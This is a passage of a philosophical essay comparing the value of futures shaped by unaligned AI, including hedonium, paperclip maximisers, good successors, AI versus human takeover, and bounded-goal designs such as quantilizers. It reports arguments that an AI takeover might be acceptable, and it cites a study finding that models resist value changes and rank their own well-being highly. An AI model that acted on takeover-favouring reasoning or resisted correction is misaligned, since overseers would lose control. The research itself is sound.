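Desire theorists explain the reaction to the machine by saying that well-being consists in having one's desires satisfied. A desire is satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Someone in the tank who wants to write a novel may feel that they have written one, but their desire is unsatisfied because they haven't.

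The implication for hedonium is less clear, because the minds in it may not want anything. They cannot plan, and they are aware only of the present feeling. Some philosophers, however, analyse pleasure as a sensation that its subject wants to be having. If they are right, every moment of hedonium satisfies a desire, and hedonium is better than paperclips. If pleasure can occur without desire, possibly nobody in either universe gets what they want, and a strict desire theorist would have to judge the two universes equal in value.

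How close hedonium comes to the best feasible future depends on whose desires count. If we count the desires of any possible mind and weight them only by strength, the best feasible future might consist of very simple minds with strong, easily satisfied desires, and hedonium could be quite close to it. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* notes that people sometimes use "utilitronium" for matter in whatever state a utilitarian regards as ultimately valuable, which could be satisfied preferences instead of pleasure.

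If only the desires of people alive today count, both universes are disasters, because most people want to go on living and want their children to as well. The universe of pleasure would probably still be slightly better, because some people would be glad to know that a happy universe would follow them, and hardly anyone wants a universe of paperclips.

### If pleasure is one good among several

Objective-list theorists believe that several things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. Pummer (2017) notes that most philosophers who believe in more than one basic good count pleasure among them. Hedonium is therefore better than paperclips on most such views, unless the values of the goods are multiplied together, so that the absence of friendship or knowledge makes the total zero.

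Having a longer list of goods does not by itself commit these theorists to placing hedonium far below the best feasible future. Suppose a civilisation can use the energy of one star to produce 10 units of value from pleasure and 90 from friendship, knowledge and achievement. Suppose also that hedonium, which uses all of that energy for pleasure, produces 10,000 units. Anyone who simply adds up the goods must then judge hedonium a hundred times better.

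To avoid this conclusion, an objective-list theorist has to say more about how the goods combine. They could say that extra pleasure adds less and less value once there is plenty of it, or that pleasure is worth much less without the other goods. On an extreme version of the second view, well-being consists in enjoying things that are worth enjoying, such as a real friendship. The pleasure in hedonium is not about anything, so it might be worth no more than a paperclip. This is one of the few serious views on which the two universes are equally good even though one is full of genuine pleasure.

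### Variety and Homogeneity

So far the comparison has depended on how good each experience is for whoever has it. In *The Saturation View*, a draft that grew out of work with Tarsney, MacAskill (2026) argues that a universe of hedonium has another fault, its uniformity.

MacAskill asks us to compare two worlds with the same vast number of inhabitants. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and the lives differ enormously in physical form, personality, interests and accomplishments. Some are slightly better than others. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives exactly the same life. MacAskill thinks that Variety is better, yet almost every prominent theory of how to compare populations favours Homogeneity. The proof needs only two principles:

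- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same individuals, and everyone is at least as well off in one of them and someone is better off, that world is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of well-being, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety has only three people, whose well-being is 8, 9 and 10. By Pareto, the world would be better if everyone were at 10 and each person kept the same kind of life. Homogeneity consists of three copies of the person at 10, so it has the same levels of well-being as this improved world, and by Anonymity the two are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

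The proof applies to any theory that satisfies both principles, including theories that rank outcomes by total or average well-being. Digital minds could make the result matter in practice. A civilisation could search for the mind that yields the most well-being per unit of resources and then run as many copies of it as physically possible. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

The problem doesn't depend on hedonism, because the inhabitants of Homogeneity could also have knowledge, achievements and every other good on an objective list. A reader commenting on MacAskill's work suggests that some lists might reduce the problem. If friendship counts towards well-being and requires friends who differ from one another, the best thing to copy is a whole community instead of a single person. The reader does not find a universe of copies of an improved Earth obviously worse than a more varied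 one.

MacAskill considers two ways to explain away the preference for Variety. Variety may be valuable only because it helps people explore and learn, or we may prefer a future that contains a bit of everything because we are unsure what is valuable. He doubts that these explain the whole preference. He imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything in human history, which never happens because another moment is very slightly better for the same resources and the universe repeats that one almost endlessly instead. He sees this as a tremendous loss.

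Michelangelo's original *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and the thousandth replica seems to add less value than the second. Perhaps an experience also adds less value each time it is repeated.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill proposes that each further copy of an experience is good but adds less value than the last. Each experience has a type, which depends on features such as its emotional quality, complexity and content, but not on its level of well-being. Making the pleasure in hedonium more intense therefore does not make it more varied. The types form a kind of landscape in which similar ones are close together.

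An experience adds its well-being to its own place in the landscape and to a small area around it. MacAskill compares this to lighting up a colour wheel. Sending more current to one part of the wheel makes it brighter, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and never beyond a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. Some regions may be able to hold more value than others.

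As a simplified example, suppose there are 1,000 types of experience that don't overlap. A type with a total well-being of *w* contributes 1 − e⁻ʷ to the value of the world. Within a type, one unit of well-being contributes 0.63, five units contribute 0.993, and no amount contributes more than 1. The last column of the table divides each world's value by 1,000, the maximum possible.

| Future | Well-being of each type present | Value | Share of maximum |
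|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | none | 0 | 0 |
| A million units on one type | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| A million units across 20 types | 50,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| A thousand units across all 1,000 types | 1 | 632 | 0.63 |
| A million units across all 1,000 types | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

If hedonium puts the million units of well-being into one type, it is better than paperclips but has only a thousandth of the value of the best world. A future with a thousandth as much well-being as hedonium, spread over every type, is worth 632 times as much.

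MacAskill's toy case has the same ranking but a much smaller gap. It arranges nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid, and a cell's brightness is *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the well-being it receives. The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or bad. Well-being in any of the eight outer cells spreads equally over that cell and the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A cell in the middle of a side touches five others, so a monoculture there can brighten only six cells, and its value stays below 6 however large it grows, while the value of a varied world can approach 9. For example, 480 units of well-being are worth about 5.9 if they are all in one such cell and about 8.8 if they are divided equally among the outer cells.

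A monoculture can reach two thirds of the maximum value in the toy case, but only a thousandth in the example with 1,000 types, because one type can cover much more of the landscape in the toy case. MacAskill thinks that a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and that any one experience would reach only a tiny part of it. The value of hedonium would then be extremely close to 0.

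MacAskill uses the types in this landscape and the distances between them mainly to get plausible verdicts, and does not claim to have measured them. The view is therefore not independent evidence of how much worse a monoculture is. Someone who thought hedonium was worth half as much as the best future could choose a landscape that gave that answer.

Copies still have value on this view. MacAskill prefers a version in which value rises almost in proportion to well-being until there are vast numbers of similar experiences, so a second copy of a blissful experience is worth nearly as much as the first. Each unit in the 1,000-type example would then have to stand for an astronomical number of experiences. Bostrom discussed and rejected a different theory in 2006, on which exact copies of an experience are a single experience. If that were true, hedonium made of perfect copies would contain only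 one moment of pleasure. But giving some background object a different shade in each copy would restore the hedonium's full value, so the theory seems to MacAskill to miss what is wrong with a monoculture.

In his responses to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill points out that even a diverse and joyful civilisation could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its inhabitants were human-like, with no alien or artificial forms of life. The third row of the table shows such a future, supposing that human-like experiences take up 20 of the 1,000 types. It is 20 times better than hedonium but still loses 98% of the possible value. Anyone who relies on the Saturation View to reject hedonium has to accept that many futures most people would love are also far from the best.

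### Objections to valuing variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that turning Homogeneity into Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. In the three-person example, two people have a well-being of 8 and 9 instead of 10.

MacAskill replies that the value of variety lies in the pattern of good things in the world, not in a benefit to particular individuals. A strict rule against such values would also exclude any value that art, knowledge or the natural environment has apart from its effects on well-being. MacAskill also compares the universe to a single life. Most people, if offered an extremely long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if the repetition could never bore them. At some moments they would have less than the best possible experience, but the life as a whole seems better. If the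 boundaries between people are not morally fundamental, as many utilitarians believe, variety may make the universe better in the same way.

The appeal to art and nature shows that Thornley's principle has a drawback, though a person who thinks that only well-being matters will gladly accept it. The comparison with a single life is less persuasive. Someone who chooses a varied life has a preference about that life as a whole and can usually remember its different parts, but no one has the same relation to a universe of separate minds. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we may all be living one life, but a critic who doesn't already find monoculture troubling has little reason to agree.

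Another objection is that the value of a new life should not depend on what happens elsewhere. On the Saturation View, it can depend on what the ancient Egyptians experienced, or on how many aliens there are. MacAskill answers that other lives affect the value of a new one only when the experiences are very similar and extremely numerous. If history already contained trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new.

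A commenter on MacAskill's work argues that an infinite universe, if large and varied enough, would already contain every type of experience infinitely many times, so more of any experience would add no value. Neither hedonium nor a utopia could then make the world better than paperclips would. MacAskill's draft offers a way to preserve the ranking by using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, quantities greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Hedonium would still be better than paperclips, but only by an infinitesimal amount.

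MacAskill considers extremely bad worlds the greatest difficulty. If the badness of suffering levels off as the value of pleasure does, then once there is enough of one kind of agony, more of it makes almost no difference. Adding a huge number of victims together with one mildly pleasant new experience could then count as an improvement. If the badness of suffering instead grows without limit, a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh a near-certain utopia. MacAskill leans towards treating pleasure and suffering alike and setting the limit on suffering astronomically high, but accepts that the problem remains in principle.

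### People who would welcome hedonium

Some commenters on MacAskill's draft think that Homogeneity is the best possible future. They can point out that our usual reasons for wanting variety, such as boredom and curiosity, don't apply to a mind that feels neither. Our sense of how good a pleasure can be may also be unreliable. Shulman notes that evolution would tend to make the pain of a deadly injury stronger than the pleasure of sex, since death reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single sexual act increases it. Artificial minds have no such limit, so hedonium could be far more pleasant than anything a human has felt.

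According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom also urges readers not to reflexively dismiss perfect, permanent bliss. It disgusts us partly because the closest things we know, such as drugs and pornography, are shallow. Better bliss might feel like walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy of seeing one's first child born. This is a good reply to people who find artificial pleasure distasteful in general, but experiencing the woods requires faculties that an efficient maker of hedonium would remove.

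In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaned towards a compromise in which the AI would convert nearly everything into hedonium but leave the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants. There would still be a hundred billion galaxies of hedonium, so a hedonist would lose only about one part in a hundred billion of the possible value.

Häggström thinks the fraction is misleading. Saving the Milky Way affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the hedonium elsewhere should be irrelevant to the decision. If hedonism is correct, Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ flourishing beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which would be a far greater wrong than any in human history. Häggström also prefers the preserve, but doubts Bostrom's claim that this preference is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

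The preserve is much easier to defend on the Saturation View. In the 1,000-type example, suppose the AI gives up 1% of its hedonium, or 10,000 units. Other experiences are less efficient to produce, so the same resources yield only 1,000 units, which the AI spreads evenly over 200 other types, five units each. The value of the universe then rises from 1 to about 200. Total pleasure falls by at most 1%, and someone unsure whether hedonism or the Saturation View is right might well accept that loss.

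In *Losing the Future*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider galaxies full of hedonium, meaning copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. They think this would probably be a tragedy beyond comprehension compared with the richer, more varied and happier future it replaced. They want the future to contain people who care about one another and live full lives.

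Their judgement is about how far hedonium falls short, so hedonium could still be much better than paperclips. In the same piece they call an AI that values happiness the "optimistic case". They worry more about a future in which machines have enclosed the stars for thousands of light years around to collect their energy, and nobody is happy about it. They guess that the chance of a superintelligence caring about consciousness is significantly below 50%, and the chance of it caring about happy experiences is lower still.

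## How much an arbitrary goal's outcome would be worth

Paperclips scored 0 in the comparison with hedonium on the assumption that nobody in the paperclip universe feels anything. But that universe would contain machines that dig, smelt and plan, and an AI that achieves its goal on an enormous scale. If the machines have valuable experiences, or the AI's success itself has value, a partial goal may have less of an advantage over an arbitrary one.

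### Where a paperclip universe might have value

Few moral theories imply that the paperclips themselves have any value. They could have value if some objects are good even when nobody ever experiences them, but people who hold that view are usually thinking of great paintings or wild landscapes. Knowledge is a likelier source of value, since even a paperclip maximiser would do science as a means to its goal. But Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), thinks it might have no art or music, since in humans these may come mostly from a drive to signal to one another.

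Hedonists, and nearly everyone who counts pleasure as one of several goods, think the experiences of the minds doing the work matter. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who enjoy making paperclips. Barnett sees no great moral difference between an AI's desire for a paperclip and a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch. If buying the watch is good, that is because of what it does for the buyer, not because the watch itself is important.

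Preference utilitarians judge a future by how far it satisfies the preferences of those in it. On some versions of the view, the AI's success is good even if the AI feels nothing, though how good is less clear. A lone maximiser is only one agent, and satisfying its preferences would be little value to get from billions of galaxies. The total would be larger if the AI ran trillions of copies of itself and each copy's preferences counted separately. Even then, it would presumably be far below the total for simple minds with easily satisfied desires, since a paperclip maximiser always wants more paperclips than it has.

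### Whether success would feel like anything

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, scores what an agent does with a number called a reward. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against treating a high reward as happiness. If the two were the same, a paperclip maximiser would be happy whenever it made a paperclip, yet few people would think its universe wonderful. The essay also considers an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain", where moving the switch to "pleasure" doesn't make anything feel good.

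The essay proposes valuing other minds only to the extent that their experiences resemble human ones. A commenter replies that a species without humour or friendship could dismiss ours on the same grounds, and would be mistaken. The essay's author denies that this would be a mistake, because there are no objective moral facts. But one can accept the point about the switch without denying that such facts exist. The commenter also doubts that every satisfied reward function has value, but still thinks that strange conscious experiences could be very good.

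Current training methods give another reason not to equate reward with pleasure. In reply to Barnett, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network from the outside. The network does not receive its score as an input, so it is hard to see how it could experience the score as pleasant.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an efficient optimiser would feel anything. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that the chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human players without being conscious. They also discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that could solve a vast range of problems by following a single equation, no step of which seems to involve experience. But AIXI would need infinite computing power, so we can't infer from it how a machine with limited resources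 would have to think.

Yudkowsky and Soares's more important argument is that the same job can usually be done in many ways. Fireflies make light with an enzyme, while deep-sea anglerfish get it from glowing bacteria. Humans feel curious when they investigate surprises, but another mind might investigate them without the feeling. Evolved designs are seldom the best possible, so even an AI that started out conscious might find more efficient ways to do whatever consciousness did for it. It would then have no reason to stay conscious unless it valued consciousness for its own sake, which they think is well under 50% likely.

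Barnett expects unaligned AIs to be conscious, for three reasons:

- Octopuses are widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness therefore seems to have evolved more than once.
- Leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which an AI could do in a similar way.
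- AIs will learn from human culture, and robots will deal with the physical world, so the pressures that made animals conscious may also act on machines.

Shah is less confident, because an animal has to learn and act with the same brain, whereas AI developers can separate learning from acting. Pleasure and pain might solve a problem that only animals have. Shah gives roughly a 20% chance that some explanation of this kind is right, and calls the number made up.

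Barnett's reasons are mostly about the AIs that people will build, while Yudkowsky and Soares are also talking about what those AIs would turn themselves into. Both could be right, because a conscious AI might take over and then, over the next thousand years, replace its conscious workers with more efficient ones that feel nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some very deep kind of thinking might be conscious in its most efficient form, but they doubt that a machine making as many tiny titanium cubes as possible would spend most of its matter and energy on such thinking.

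### Christiano's good successor

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in 2018 which unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity. He counts an AI as a good successor if giving it control of the world is better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the future under an aligned AI is worth 1, the future under a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. If the future under an aligned AI is worth only 0.5, the threshold is 0.45.

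Christiano distinguishes two easily confused questions: whether an AI is a moral patient, meaning a being whose suffering matters, and whether we should be glad to see its preferences satisfied. An AI could be a moral patient without having preferences we should be glad to see satisfied, and then it would be wrong both to mistreat it and to hand it the universe. People who expect to be happy with whatever AIs choose tend to compare them to children. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and doing something like maximising profit. Companies may also build AIs that are very good at winning our sympathy, so our sympathy could be a poor guide.

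Christiano still thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and defends this with a thought experiment that he admits is implausible:

1. We simulate a planet like Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces a civilisation.
2. Shortly before the civilisation reaches our level of development, we test whether its members are "nice". They pass if they would hand their own world to a nice simulated civilisation instead of risking extinction.
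3. If they pass, we show them the real world and give them control of it.

If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world and gain another, which seems better than each taking a 10% risk of extinction. The test prevents less generous civilisations from keeping their own world and gaining a second one. We also have a selfish reason to take part, because we might be in the simulation ourselves, and if so, we would get out by being generous.

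The proposal has serious gaps. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* (2023) points out that it depends heavily on the word "nice", which is hard to define even among humans. Fully simulating a civilisation that runs its own simulations would also take too much computing power, so we would have to predict how aliens would behave in a situation we had never seen them in.

Even if the proposal worked, we would learn little from it about the value of a goal like making paperclips. The simulated people would be unaligned in the sense that nobody had trained them to do what we want. But they would have evolved as we did, and we would have chosen them for their generosity, so their goals would probably overlap a great deal with ours. The thought experiment makes it plausible that a civilisation with somewhat different but overlapping values could be worth nearly as much as our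 own, while a random goal would probably fail the test.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own ends would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He thought that with more reflection his estimate could fall to 0% or rise above 90%. He also thought that we should much prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, because of option value, the benefit of keeping choices open. People with an aligned AI could study the question for a thousand years and still create the successor, but if they handed over control first and the successor turned out badly, they couldn't take control back.

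*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, keeps the same order of events. It argues that once AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested, we should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect on philosophy.

A successor's value also does not give it a right to replace us. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own, but Alexander thinks nearly everyone would still want humanity to fight back.

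### The utilitarian case for unaligned AI

Option value is worth less if we have no reason to trust the people who will use it. Barnett argues that aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the universe as possible. Total utilitarianism gives human preferences no special status, few humans are utilitarians, and many human preferences conflict with utilitarian aims. For example, most people want to preserve wild habitats, even where the land could hold data centres running huge numbers of happy minds. If unaligned AIs are conscious and care less about habitats, they might even do better by utilitarian standards.

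Barnett limits this conclusion to total utilitarianism. Alignment is clearly valuable to someone who cares about the survival of the human species, or about the people alive now, since an unaligned AI might kill them all.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett about where value would come from. Greenblatt expects nearly all of it to come from agents deliberately trying to create good lives, and very little from the side effects of economic activity. Suppose a unit of computing power creates 1,000 units of value when someone uses it to create good lives, and 1 unit when it is used for anything else. A civilisation with 100 units of computing power that devotes just one of them to creating good lives gets 1,000 units of value from that one and 99 from the rest, or 1,099 in total. A civilisation that devotes none gets 100, so the first civilisation's outcome is about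 eleven times better.

Greenblatt also thinks the altruists' share could be large even if altruists are a minority. Suppose 10% of wealth belongs to people who reflect carefully on morality and want to use computing power to do good. The other 90% belongs to people who compete for status, perhaps by buying land on Earth or the most impressive stars. The altruists could then buy most of the remaining universe cheaply, because hardly anyone else wants it.

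Barnett answered that a being who creates intense happiness for itself adds as much to the total as one who creates the same happiness for others, so selfish spending should not count as a side effect. Greenblatt replied that selfish people have little reason to create more people, and that about ten billion humans enjoying themselves would use the universe very inefficiently. This is a good reply about humans, but selfish AIs might copy themselves freely. Greenblatt's case would then depend on whether those AIs would have experiences worth creating.

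Shah offered a simple model of why anyone with definite values should prefer to keep humans in charge. Suppose there are a million values that an agent could build from human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity gives your value a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds some number *S* of the million values, chosen at random. It has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of holding yours, and gives it a weight of 1/*S* if it does. The expected weight is 1/1,000,000 whatever *S* is, so the aligned AI is a thousand times better for you.

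Barnett thinks this model overstates how accidental utilitarianism is. Many kinds of intelligent being might decide to create good experiences because the idea is simple, just as many civilisations might build pyramids. Shah suspects that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, all of which AIs may lack.

Both sides accept that an agent who tries to create good lives will create far more of them than one who doesn't, but they disagree about whether unaligned AIs would try. Barnett's best case is therefore an AI that cares about conscious experience, which is a partial goal rather than an arbitrary one. If the AI's only final goal were paperclips, the only sources of value left in Barnett's argument would be the workers' experiences and the satisfaction of the AI's preferences.

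### Random goals and trained goals

Developers train a network to predict human text and then reward it for being helpful or for completing tasks, so its goals aren't drawn at random from all possible goals. A goal drawn that way would almost certainly have nothing to do with people. Barnett expects the training to produce preferences that resemble human ones without matching them. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI with a thousand goals that are all weird and alien, and say they know of no law by which gradient descent tends to produce caring minds. They allow that an AI might come to value pleasure and consciousness, because these are fairly simple solutions to problems that many minds face, but they consider humour a much stranger thing to end up with.

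Tom Davidson compares AI with human rulers in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish and cruel. Developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to have better values than the average person.

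But the average AI may not be the one that takes over. If only those with bad values seize power, the outcome depends on how bad the worst cases are, and Davidson is less certain about AI values than about human ones. Suppose, for illustration, that people's values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Those below −1, about 16% of each group, seize power. These people average about −1.5 and these AIs about −2.1, even though the typical AI is better than the typical person.

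Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AIs, because an AI might seize power more because it is willing to break rules than because it has bad aims. A takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good goals. A human who seized power would probably be unusually selfish, and might be sadistic or vengeful, which an AI is less likely to be. On balance, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

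Davidson also gives a reason to be less optimistic about later systems. A growing share of training may take place in automated environments that reward an AI for finishing software projects or winning games. Such training could produce drives to make steady progress, use resources well and avoid unnecessary work. An AI with only these drives could waste most of the universe. Davidson expects that some training in kindness would remain and that the AI would still create a lot of value. This mixture of kindness and other drives would be a partial goal with a large arbitrary component.

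### What language models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what goals training has produced so far. In *Utility Engineering*, they tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

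They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

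This worked better with larger language models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. If they are right, training on human text does not give models random goals.

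Some of the preferences were still disturbing. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were strongly averse to gaining power by force, though a few capable ones were not. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, although the results do not show them actively resisting. These are recognisably human concerns given strange weights, so they are closer to a distorted version of human values than to a desire for paperclips.

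However, the design makes that result more likely. People chose the 500 outcomes and described them in ordinary language, so the study could not detect a model's strong preference for something nobody had thought of. Averaging over both orders can also make a model look indifferent when it has ignored the question, because a model that always answered "A" would seem to choose each outcome half the time.

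Later studies support the finding that the answers are consistent, but raise doubts about what they mean. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, asking about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the study also reports that, in behavioural experiments using the same rankings, the models' stated preferences differed from what motivated them.

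In some cases, models' choices depend heavily on wording. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models choose between films. For the four largest models, rankings barely changed when the researchers reworded the question about preference, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When they asked instead for a recommendation for a general audience, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about 0.3. The researchers conclude that a preference differs from a recommendation. The word "prefer" may also prompt a model to answer as a film critic would. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. Changing how the scenario was framed shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but hardly affected others.

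The experiments are therefore decent evidence that current models represent human values in an orderly way, but only weak evidence about what a superintelligence developed from them would build. A machine that ranks 500 familiar outcomes sensibly could still rank something bizarre above all of them because of extremal Goodhart.

### How the gap changes

If only experiences matter and nobody in the paperclip universe has any, that universe is worth 0, so a partial goal's advantage equals the full value of its outcome. For example, if a universe of pleasure is worth 0.25, the advantage is 0.25.

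The gap in value need not shrink if the paperclip machine's workers enjoy themselves. A machine that makes hedonium also needs miners and planners, and they would presumably feel much the same. If the workers' experiences add 0.001 to each universe, the paperclip universe scores 0.001 and the hedonium universe 0.251, so the gap is still 0.25. Counting the AI's own preferences doesn't change the gap either, since both machines get what they want. If that is worth 0.05 in each case, the paperclip universe is no longer worthless, but the hedonium universe is still worth 0.25 more. Suffering among the workers would likewise lower both scores, perhaps below 0.

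Valuing AI minds therefore makes the arbitrary outcome less bad but doesn't narrow the gap much. The gap closes only if these shared sources of value make up almost everything that matters. That might be true for a preference utilitarian who thinks every satisfied agent counts equally and bare pleasure counts for nothing.

The answer depends more on what an unaligned AI would want. If training on human data usually leaves some human values in place, a failed attempt at alignment would tend to produce a partial goal. If Christiano's guess of 25% is right and an aligned AI's future would be worth 1, an unaligned AI's future would be worth 0.25 on average, and a developer would gain nothing by deliberately building a pleasure maximiser. A paperclip maximiser's future would still be worth far less than a pleasure maximiser's, but it would no longer be the likely alternative.

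## Goals limited in amount: a finite target or a small share for humans

The hedonium machine and the paperclip machine both use every star they can reach, because more matter always lets them make more hedonium or more paperclips. A capped goal seems to remove this incentive. A million paperclips weigh about a tonne, so a superintelligence whose only goal was to make that many could finish in a day and leave everything else alone.

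Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI with a finite target might never stop checking its work. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if it has made exactly one million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It makes the paperclips and counts them, but it can't rule out that a sensor was faulty or that it hallucinated the whole job. If it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a billion, stopping now has an expected utility of 0.999999999. More sensors and computers might let it find and fix half of the possible mistakes, which would add 0.0000000005. The goal doesn't penalize building sensors and computers, so building them has a higher expected utility than stopping. Halving the chance of a mistake again might take ten times as much hardware, and the AI would build that too. Bostrom calls this failure infrastructure profusion, according to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 12*.

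The cap limits the AI's utility to 1, but an AI that is never completely certain always expects slightly less than 1. Asking for exactly a million paperclips helps a little, because the AI then has no use for spares, whereas one that wanted at least a million could make millions more to guard against a miscount. But the AI that wants exactly a million can still use any computer that would help it count.

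### Deadlines

*Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the over-verification problem and explains that people avoid it partly because they have other things to do. Someone who goes home ten times to check that the oven is off will miss a day's work. But extra goals don't help if they all invite the same endless checking. In the essay's example, an AI wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch. Any of them could be fake, so each goal gives the AI a reason to turn the Earth into computers that might detect a fake.

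The essay proposes limiting the goal in time as well as in amount. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued that an AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would not hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. The essay replies that the AI could deliver the milk first and then convert the Earth into resources for checking that it had succeeded. A goal of delivering the milk within ten minutes is safer, because after the deadline the AI can no longer correct a mistake and so has no reason to keep checking.

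A deadline should help, but Bostrom's argument still applies because the AI can't be certain that the deadline has passed. If it has no other goal and assigns a one-in-a-trillion chance to its clock being fast, it still does slightly better by its own estimate if it keeps working. Its designers would have to add a small penalty for activity that outweighs gains of this size.

The essay also defends repeating targets, such as exactly ten million paperclips a year. It argues that if the AI dismantled the Earth to recount this year's paperclips, it might provoke human resistance or a geological disaster, either of which could interrupt next year's production. Either is also more likely than a miscount that has survived thousands of recounts. This argument is weaker for a superintelligence, which people may have no hope of resisting. A yearly target with no end date also gives the AI billions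 of years of production to protect, and so a reason to remove anything that might interfere, including people.

### Plans that are good enough

Designers could instead limit how hard the AI pursues its goal. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 99% chance of producing the million paperclips. Once a plan meets that threshold, a one-in-a-billion doubt about success no longer matters to the AI.

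But extreme plans pass the threshold too. Running one factory for a day might have a 99.5% chance of success, and seizing every factory on Earth might have a 99.9999% chance. The satisficer has no reason to prefer the modest plan, so its choice may depend on which one it thinks of first. Building a maximiser and giving it the job would also pass. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, treats this as an obvious objection to satisficing and announces an alternative by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor.

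### Quantilizers

Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution γ, which assigns each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top ones that together have probability *q* under γ, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ. If γ consists of 1,000 equally likely ways in which an engineer might make paperclips, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one of the best 100 at random.

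This puts a limit on harm. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative and which the AI's utility function may ignore completely. The quantilizer discards most actions and makes each of the others at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. It follows that

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under γ.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. If an engineer would do something catastrophic once in ten billion tries, a 0.01-quantilizer imitating that engineer would do it at most once in a hundred million tries. A maximiser would do it every time if it was the best way to make paperclips. Taylor also proves that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility.

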